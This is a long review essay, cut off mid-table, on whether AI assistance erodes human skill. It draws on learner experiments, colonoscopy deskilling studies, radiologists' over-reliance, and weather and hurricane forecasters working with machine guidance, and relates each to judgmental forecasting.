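
AI help may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solution to each problem. After five to twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

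| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / controls | Skipped: AI group / controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 controls and only six of the 191 people with AI, which left a stronger control group. For the repeat experiment, Liu and colleagues instead screened everyone with an unaided pretest. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). For reading, both differences were significant.

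In the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. This doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers harmful, because participants chose how to use the assistant. People who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the controls, and the assistant can hardly have caused that. More able or more determined people probably chose to work alone, and the three easy pretest problems were too few to detect this.

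The drop probably reflects lower effort or less warming up more than lost knowledge, since adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They did not test either explanation directly. Participants also earned the same whether they tried or not, so an analyst whose job depends on the result may give up less quickly.

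A drop in effort would matter for forecasting even if people kept their skills. In the Good Judgment Project, updating forecasts and time spent thinking predicted accuracy better than intelligence and political knowledge did. Someone used to getting a probability in seconds may not spend an hour looking for a base rate when the AI is down. Nobody in these experiments had to work on one problem for an hour or return to it over weeks.

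### Judging claims about the world

The task closest to forecasting comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fabricated, and stated how confident they were. They attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot could search the web, and it argued for the correct verdict for up to nine rounds.

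People judged news stories about 21 percentage points more accurately when they talked to the chatbot. Their accuracy on new stories they judged alone afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of that fall came from missing more fabricated stories, and they got no better at recognising real ones.

Performance at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill, because participants had not yet used the chatbot that day. It fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The clear decline therefore appeared only when performance was measured minutes after people had used the AI. Tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot could explain that decline just as well as a loss of skill could, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge some recovery between sessions.

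The study had no group that did the same sessions without AI, so we don't know whether a month of ordinary practice would have worked better. Of the 105 people recruited, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The title's claim that the dialogues built no lasting skill is easier to defend than the paper's warning that AI may degrade people's abilities in the long term.

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversation styles associated with better judgment later. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. This fits the idea that making an effort while learning lowers performance at first but improves it later. But the later benefit was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers had sorted conversations by 21 strategies, so one or two results like that could easily be chance.

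Judging a news story, like forecasting, requires people to weigh sources, plausibility and their own confidence. But participants also had to spot visual flaws in AI-generated pictures, a skill that doesn't help in predicting an election. The truth about each story was already known, unlike the outcome of a forecast. Before the study, the researchers had also removed six items that their system got wrong, so participants had little reason to learn when to distrust the chatbot, which is one of the main things a forecaster working with AI needs to know.

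### From exercises to forecasts

The puzzle, programming and persistence experiments each took about an hour or less, and the month-long study had only three sessions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. This suggests that the harm can last beyond a single session and that some people avoid it. But the users chose whether to use AI, and those losing interest in improving may have used it more.

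The people in the randomised experiments were mostly learning something new or doing short exercises, so the results are more relevant to whether learners acquire skills than to whether experts, such as doctors who have read scans for years, lose them. AI also doesn't always harm learners. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who studied a new topic with ordinary chatbots did better on an unaided test a week later.

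These tasks differ from forecasting mainly in that each had a right answer the AI could supply. Copying a correct solution to a fraction problem gives full marks, and in the puzzle and fraction experiments learners could also see the solution within minutes of a mistake. A forecaster who copies an AI's 70% has copied an estimate, which no single outcome can confirm. Forecasters learn so little from each outcome that they might lose less per question by giving up their own attempts than the pupils in Turkey did. But they also get so few chances to learn that wasting them matters more.

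The results probably apply best to the parts of forecasting that someone can check quickly. If a trainee misreads the resolution criteria, chooses a poor comparison class or makes an arithmetic error when combining two probabilities, a colleague can point out the mistake the same day. A trainee who always leaves these steps to an AI misses the kind of correction that the programmers without AI got from their error messages. There is much less reason to extend the results to the final judgment of how far to move from a base rate, because nobody can check it that quickly.

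A three-phase test of forecasting itself would be slow but feasible. Researchers would have two large groups forecast the same questions unaided, give one group AI for a season, then take it away and have both groups forecast a new set. Each unaided phase would need many questions, and the researchers would have to wait for them to resolve before comparing scores.

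## Whether experienced clinicians lose skill

Medicine is a good place to look for deskilling because doctors with decades of experience now use AI for work they used to do alone. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The most direct tests of whether this happens have been in colonoscopy.

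In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. An AI detection system marks suspicious spots on the live video.

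Colonoscopy is unusually well suited to measuring unaided skill, because doctors do the same task with the AI on or off and a clinic does enough procedures to reveal a modest change. But nobody counts the adenomas that doctors miss, so a falling detection rate can mean either that doctors got worse or that their patients had fewer adenomas. A worse Brier score is ambiguous in the same way, since the questions may have been harder.

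### A fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures to give the doctors time to get used to it.

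Before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). After they started, they found them in 145 of 648 procedures done without it (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the interval was calculated as if the procedures were independent, but only 19 doctors did them all.

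With the AI on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), no better than the same doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. This makes the result harder to interpret. Using AI may have lowered the doctors' unaided rate by six points, and having it on may have raised the rate by three. Or the patients who came in early 2022 may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates, and the AI may have helped a little.

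The trial assigned AI at random by date, which allows a fair comparison only between procedures done with and without AI after it was introduced. Those differed by three points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The claim of deskilling depends on comparing the periods before and after AI was introduced, and random assignment does not make that comparison fair.

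The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. But these counts leave out screening, which the extra diagnostic work partly replaced, so the doctors may not have been much busier, and the change in patients is the bigger concern.

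The recorded differences between patients before and after exposure to AI can't explain much of the fall. The median age dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone could produce a six-point fall only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The share of men rose, which would tend to increase detection because men have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma after exposure to AI.

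The remaining possible explanations are factors that nobody recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If the doctors had started to hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any ability to recognise them.

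*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with two other measures that did not fall significantly, but these are weaker evidence against skill loss than they seem. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071), about a fifth, the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, stayed level at about 0.06 per procedure, but those are rare, and a slightly less attentive doctor would probably miss the small ones first.

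The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest rate went from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the one with the lowest went from 21.7% to 20.9%. Regression to the mean may partly explain why the best centres fell most, since a centre that scores high partly by luck will usually score lower next time. But it doesn't explain why the four centres fell as a group, because the sample included the low scorers too.

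### Japan and Norway

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such decline at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers excluded many patients, including those with known polyps and those examined by novices, then matched 2,356 people examined with AI to 2,356 similar people examined without it.

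They then tracked each group of doctors with a running total that moves up or down after every procedure, depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was available improved even in rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no clear change when they worked without AI.

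The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) is too generous in calling this the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so nobody knows whether the good detectors would have improved as much through three more years of ordinary practice. The editorial also notes that the study covered only one centre and included no beginners, and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

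Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different problem. Doctors in the rooms without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI prompts to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but in making it the team concedes that the matching was imperfect.

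The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues. In it, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This is the three-phase test that researchers used on learners, but without a comparison group. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be counted without laboratory confirmation.

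The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. That interval allows for a fall of about five percentage points, so the result only narrowly rules out a loss as large as the Polish one. These figures exclude small adenomas, which AI is best at pointing out.

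The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for changes in their patients, the first and last phases did not clearly differ (odds ratio 1.03). The doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice between those phases, so they might have been expected to improve. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether AI held them back or they had already levelled off.

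### Why the studies disagree

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked unaided | Alternating with AI, in the first months after it arrived | Alternating with AI, over three years | After they had stopped using AI |
| Share of procedures without AI at that stage | 47% | About half | All |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No clear change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. This could reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results, but it doesn't account for the Japanese result, because the doctors in Japan also alternated between working with and without AI. They did so in about the same proportion as the Polish doctors, so a lack of unaided practice can't easily explain why only the Polish doctors got worse.

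The length of the studies may matter more. If doctors became careless when the AI was new and then adjusted, a three-month study would show a temporary drop that a three-year study might miss. But a skill that fades from disuse should fade further with time, so the Japanese result is some evidence against reading the Polish fall as the start of a long decline.

Changes unrelated to AI could also have affected the results over time. In Japan, three years of practice could have offset a real loss of skill. In Poland, screening was suspended in the middle of the six-month study. I would give the suspension the most weight because it changed the flow of patients just after the AI was introduced, and nobody can fully adjust for that.

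The Norwegian result has another possible explanation. Its experienced doctors detected no more with AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it. If so, taking it away would not have affected their performance.

None of these teams randomly assigned doctors to months of work with or without AI and then tested them all without it. In September 2026 the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* still described the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. Experienced endoscopists may lose skill lastingly, but of the three studies, all with weaknesses, only one supports this, and its findings are contested.

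### Lost skill or over-reliance

Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks the Polish doctors may have changed their habits instead. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. Endoscopists who have learned to wait for the AI's marks may keep waiting when it is off.

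A doctor whose unaided performance has fallen is deskilled, whether they have lost an ability or stopped using it, and the effect on the patient is the same. The remedy differs, because a doctor who has stopped using an ability might start again after a reminder or a few weeks without AI, while one who has lost it needs retraining. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, add that doctors may put the attention they save into other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work "hypothesis-generating".

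Over-reliance is a separate failure that happens while clinicians are using the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

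| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. This was not a loss of skill, because it happened within one sitting. The gap between the two columns exaggerates the harm, because right suggestions presumably raised the first column while wrong ones lowered the second. Real systems are also wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

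A smaller study that Sánchez describes includes an unaided comparison, which this one lacks. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median reader caught 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The readers seem to have treated the missing mark as a sign that nothing was there. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so this result too is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how often it does.

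Physicians who know about AI's faults can still be misled by them. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. In another team's study, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI.

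Bad advice from software can also affect doctors' decisions after the advice stops. Between 2016 and spring 2019, one vendor of medical-records software secretly built in prompts designed to increase sales of certain opioids. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, found that doctors who used the software prescribed more opioids than a control group, and remained more inclined to prescribe them after the vendor removed the prompts. Their idea of a normal prescription had shifted, which is different from losing a skill in the usual sense, and a test of medical knowledge might not have revealed the change.

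### Learning less from experience

Even if experienced clinicians keep what they know, they may stop adding to it. Sundaresan and Guler (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*, studied emergency departments in California that adopted clinical decision support, software that recommends what to do for a patient. Mortality tends to fall as a department gains experience treating patients, but this link became significantly weaker after a department adopted the software.

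Sundaresan and Guler argue that staff who follow software recommendations retain less from each case and have more trouble recalling what they do retain. They expected the effect to be strongest where cases were easy, because staff would rely on the software more, and where cases varied little, because staff would have more rigid routines for the software to disrupt. They report evidence that the effect depended on both difficulty and variety.

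A flatter learning curve doesn't mean that more patients died. If the software improved performance immediately, departments would have had less room to improve with experience, and the curve would flatten even if nobody learned any less. Departments also chose whether and when to adopt the software, and the researchers could adjust for this only with statistical methods. They measured how departments performed with the software, not how staff performed without it. The result is consistent with staff failing to acquire skill, but it comes from whole departments and can't show what any one doctor learned.

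### From finding polyps to judging probabilities

An endoscopist who uses AI still does most of the work, steering the camera, watching the screen and deciding what to remove. In Poland and Japan, the doctors also did about half of the procedures without AI. A forecaster who asks an AI for a probability can skip nearly all of the work on every question. The reassuring results from Japan and Norway therefore apply best to experienced forecasters who still make many of their own estimates, and are weak evidence about analysts who always start from the AI's number.

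The findings on over-reliance apply more readily to forecasting, and they may understate the problem there. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most with tasks like polyp detection because the doctor can easily check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, which might explain why physicians given GPT-4 did no better on difficult cases than those without it. Checking a probability is more like checking a diagnosis, because a forecaster who sees 70% when the evidence supports 40% has nothing on the screen to compare it with. However, forecasters can move partway towards a number they doubt, while a radiologist has to pick a category.

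The opioid case may be the closest parallel for experienced forecasters. If an AI slightly overestimates the probability of coups month after month, its users could come to see those numbers as normal and carry the bias into forecasts they make alone. Nobody has tested this. Users would eventually correct the bias as they saw outcomes, but for rare events that could take many years.

The Polish study also suggests how organisations could overestimate the benefit of an AI forecaster. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors' detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap arose because the doctors working without AI had already become used to having it. Zhou finds the idea hard to support without examining how each trial was run. But an office that compares its analysts' forecasts with and without AI a year after introducing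 it could easily make this mistake, and would need scores from before it adopted the AI to check.

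## Weather forecasters working with better machine guidance

Weather services have scores from before machine guidance was introduced. US forecasters have worked with computer models since the late 1950s, and they usually learn within days whether they were right. Some of their work closely resembles a forecasting tournament, because they give probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain, for which the weather service can calculate a Brier score.

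### From model to forecast

A weather forecast starts with a numerical model, a program that takes the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air and heat will move. A statistical program then corrects the output, because a model that covers a continent will miss details such as cold air collecting in one valley. A forecaster compares the result with observations and other models, adjusts it where that seems right, and issues the forecast.

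The classic way to correct a weather model's output is Model Output Statistics (MOS), which two National Weather Service meteorologists introduced in 1972. MOS uses a statistical relationship between the quantity to be forecast and other variables (Mount Washington Observatory, *KMWN MOS Verification*, 2024). Meteorologists call model output, corrected or not, "guidance".

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes a correction that the center, part of the National Weather Service, applied to temperatures in 2012. Each new estimate of a model's bias was 98% of the old estimate plus 2% of the latest error. If a model had been running 2°F too warm and its latest forecast was 7°F too warm, the estimate rose only to 2.1°F, which the program subtracted from the next forecast. The correction therefore removes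 repeated errors but changes little after a single unusual day.

Weather services also average several models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports that mixing AI forecasts with physics-based ones improved temperature and wind forecasts for the United Kingdom, especially when the two made different errors.

Scientists and programmers build the models and corrections, and the forecaster's skill lies in recognising when the guidance is wrong. In 2012, rainfall forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center relied mainly on observations for the first 6 to 12 hours. Beyond 36 hours, they relied almost entirely on blends of models they chose. Temperature forecasters weighted each model and could then edit the result at 448 places. The forecaster then has to explain the forecast to people who will act on it, but the public won't notice if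 the forecaster has left the guidance unchanged.

### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who ran scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, thought many forecasters had stopped using their knowledge of meteorology. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977), he described people who came to work, accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home. He called the slow spread of this habit "meteorological cancer". He partly blamed incentives, because managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. He doubted that such forecasters would cope in a crisis, and compared them to an athlete who never practised and then had to perform in a close game.

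Snellman favoured automation and admitted that his evidence of harm was weak. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly less accurate over six years and then improved for two. This might have been because forecasters stopped thinking for themselves and then benefited from better MOS, but he joked that the same reasoning would credit an earlier improvement to his own departure from the Chicago office. National forecasts of surface weather maps stopped improving after 1969, but that could also have been because the models had stopped improving.

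His region tried to remedy this. From 1 December 1975, it calculated how much each office's rain forecasts improved on the Brier score of MOS, and sent the offices a weekly ranking. An office that copied MOS would score zero. That winter the region issued its best rain forecasts yet, and its forecasters' lead over MOS in the later forecast periods, up to about 40 hours ahead, was the largest on record.

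The region had no comparison group of unranked offices, and one winter's weather may have suited human forecasters. The office that came first, San Francisco, also had satellite film loops, which Snellman credited with some of its success. If the ranking caused the improvement, it took only four months, which suggests that forecasters had stopped using an ability they still had. Osmani explained the fall in polyp detection in Poland in a similar way. But the forecasters could see MOS throughout, so the contest didn't measure what they could do without it.

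Snellman also worried that the official scores hid what people contributed. At 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, and MOS only 11%, yet the standard scoring method rated them about equal. An overall score can therefore hide differences in predicting the rare conditions that matter most to pilots. The hit rates alone don't show who was better, because forecasters can raise theirs just by predicting low cloud more often.

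### How much people added

Novak and colleagues made a more thorough comparison decades later. They scored rainfall forecasts with the threat score, which divides the number of correct predictions of heavy rain by the total of those correct predictions, misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and correct predictions of dry weather don't count. They scored temperature forecasts by the average size of the error.

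| Forecast | Guidance used for comparison | Human forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|
| At least an inch of rain, next day | Two US models, uncorrected | 20–40% better |
| At least an inch of rain, next day | European model, uncorrected | 5–15% better |
| Maximum temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | MOS from a US model | 4–5% better, though issued four hours earlier |
| At least an inch of rain, next day | Best corrected blend of models | No clear difference in 2012 |
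| Maximum temperature, 5 to 7 days ahead | Corrected average of European model runs | Worse in 2012 |

Human forecasters clearly improved on any single uncorrected model, but not on the best automatic combination. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright cite earlier work, from 1997, in which averages of MOS from several models did particularly well against people in forecasting contests.

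How much forecasters improved on the guidance also depended on the weather. When they changed a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, which they rarely did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Their frequent small changes reduced the error by about 5%. In forecasts of an inch of rain, their advantage over the main US model was about as large three days ahead as one day ahead. For three inches, they beat the uncorrected models mainly on the first day, and by the third day they had no clear advantage over any of the guidance.

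That US model's threat score for an inch of rain rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but human forecasters stayed ahead. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score. A similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years. This steady lead doesn't show that the forecasters kept their skill, because they had gained access to the better European model in the mid-2000s. With its help, they could have stayed just as far ahead of the US model even if their own judgment had got worse.

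### Attempts to keep forecasters skilled

Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart, who argued in 2003 that as automation spread, forecasters might lose the ability to recognise when to depart from guidance. In response, they propose that forecasters start from the best guidance available, change it only when they are confident, and soon afterwards see how their changes scored. They also recommend training forecasters on the guidance's strengths and weaknesses.

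They report that the center's lead over the European model in next-day rain forecasts nearly doubled over five years, and they think forecasters learned when to depart from the model. They credit the new approach based on their own experience, not an experiment, and other guidance may also have improved over those years.

Under this approach, people focus on a few difficult decisions, such as discarding a model that shows a tropical storm where none is forming, or correcting an error that appears only in certain weather patterns. The temperature results suggest that people add the most value with large departures. But forecasters get few chances to practise on rare events, which was the point of Snellman's comparison with athletes.

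Under other proposals, forecasters would get that practice on ordinary days, as pilots do when they schedule manual flying. Forecasters can draw weather maps by hand or work through old storms on a simulator. Snellman quoted a retired British meteorologist who regretted the end of daily map discussions and wondered whether newer forecasters understood the atmosphere as well. To find out whether such practice preserves skill, a weather service would have to compare forecasters who did it with forecasters who didn't, on cases where neither group could see the guidance.

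The Mount Washington Observatory instead worked out when each version of MOS tended to fail and gave new forecasters guidelines meant to replace some of the years of experience they would otherwise need. The guidelines probably help them forecast better in their first winter. But they might also stop new forecasters from learning to spot those failures themselves, and then they would struggle when a new model failed in new ways.

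Some meteorologists would accept losing much of the human skill in forecasting. *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) proposes that forecasters should mainly help people use the available probabilities to make decisions, and might do little forecasting themselves. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) proposes reorganising weather centres around AI while still maintaining human expertise.

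### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. In 2005 its forecasters consistently predicted storm tracks better than the physics-based models, and better than much of the consensus guidance, which combines several models (Franklin, 2006, *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*).

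The center first used AI weather models in its operations in the 2025 season. The most successful model, from Google DeepMind, learns patterns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles from *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Lower is better, and each pair of figures covers the same forecasts.

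| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The center's forecasters had DeepMind's forecasts for most of the season. Copying its storm tracks would have made their track forecasts more accurate at most lead times. Nobody could have known this when the season began, and the five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms. For intensity (the speed of the strongest winds), the two sets of forecasts had average errors within 1.5 knots of each other in the Atlantic.

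By 2026 the forecasters had a year's experience with the model, but it still predicted storm tracks better than they did. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the center's, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the center's, and the best intensity forecasts came from one of the center's own tools, which combines models and corrects their biases. The Atlantic produced only ten named storms and one hurricane all year (NOAA, 2026, *Hurricane season wrap-up*), so most of the evidence presumably comes from the busier Pacific.

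In the National Weather Service's undated interview *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that over many storms the National Hurricane Center's official forecast is more accurate and more consistent than any single model. The track results for 2025 don't fit his claim about accuracy. Consistency has more support, since the center's four- and five-day forecasts over 2023–25 changed less from one issue to the next than those of the leading models it examined, though most of those models predate the AI systems.

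Forecasters give up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady. Officials may order an evacuation because of a forecast, and reversing the order six hours later would be disruptive. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's average track error was clearly lower than the center's, but its predictions jumped around while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Part of the gap in the scores therefore comes from a deliberate choice rather than weaker judgment.

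Results were similarly split for Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026. DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, but the center's blended forecast was better on intensity (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Meteorologists told Meszaros that they often can't tell why the AI model is right or wrong. That makes it harder to learn when to overrule it.

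The center's specialists now spend much of their time deciding which models suit a particular storm and how to blend them. They also work out the storm's current structure from live aircraft and satellite data, a task that the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says an algorithm doesn't do (eNCA, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). They then translate the forecast into the dangers people on the ground will face. Since 2026 some of the center's consensus tools have included DeepMind's model, so forecasters who compare those tools with the model are no longer comparing fully independent forecasts.

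### A smaller contribution or weaker forecasters?

Machines can overtake people without anyone losing skill. In an invented example, a forecaster working without guidance misses a storm's position by 150 miles on average, the model misses by 120, and the two together miss by 100, so the forecaster reduces the model's error by 20 miles. Ten years later, the model misses by 60 miles and the forecaster can't improve on it. The official error would be 60 miles whether the forecaster's unaided error was still 150 miles or had grown to 200.

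Official hurricane forecasts have become more accurate. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports record accuracy at every lead time in the Atlantic in 2024, and eastern Pacific forecasts set records from one to five days ahead in 2025. The National Hurricane Center also compares its errors with those of a simple formula based on past storms and the current storm's motion, which shows whether a season was unusually easy. But these figures measure how well forecasters do with machine guidance, and the formula adjusts for the difficulty of the storms, not for improvements in that guidance.

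None of these comparisons measures deskilling, because Snellman, Novak's team and the hurricane center all scored forecasters who could see the guidance. Bosart's warning remains plausible, but one would expect better machines to shrink the human contribution even if he were wrong.

Weather services could test their forecasters' unaided skill more easily than most employers could test their own staff's. They could give forecasters the observations from old, unfamiliar storms, hide the machine guidance and compare the forecasts with what happened. If they repeated the test every few years with the same people and equally difficult storms, they could see whether that skill was falling. Testing new recruits as well would help show whether recruits were failing to acquire it.

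For people who forecast politics or economics, the western region's contest may be the most useful precedent, because it gave forecasters a reason to think even when they had good guidance. A similar contest would be harder to run outside meteorology, where forecasts accumulate more slowly. An office that forecasts rain for three periods a day at two stations makes about 720 forecasts in a four-month winter, while an analyst who answers forty questions a year would need 18 years to make that many.

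## When AI works as a trainer

AI could shorten that wait by giving forecasters something to learn from before a question's outcome is known. It can show them many worked cases with evidence and answers. It can also act as an opponent or critic at any hour, and suggest options they hadn't considered. Medical trainees, chess players and professional Go players have improved their unaided performance with such help, though forecasting shares only some of the conditions they trained in.

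### Learning from worked cases

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Everyone heard a one-hour lecture and watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. They then judged 30 new scans as benign or malignant and rated their confidence in each answer.

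The first experiment had 336 novices. For half of them, the workshop included an AI system's reading of each case. The system outlined the nodule (a small growth in the lung), gave a probability that it was cancer, and listed seven features such as its volume and location. The researchers also randomly chose who would see the AI's readings during the 30-scan task, which produced four groups of 84.

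| AI in the workshop | AI during the task | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
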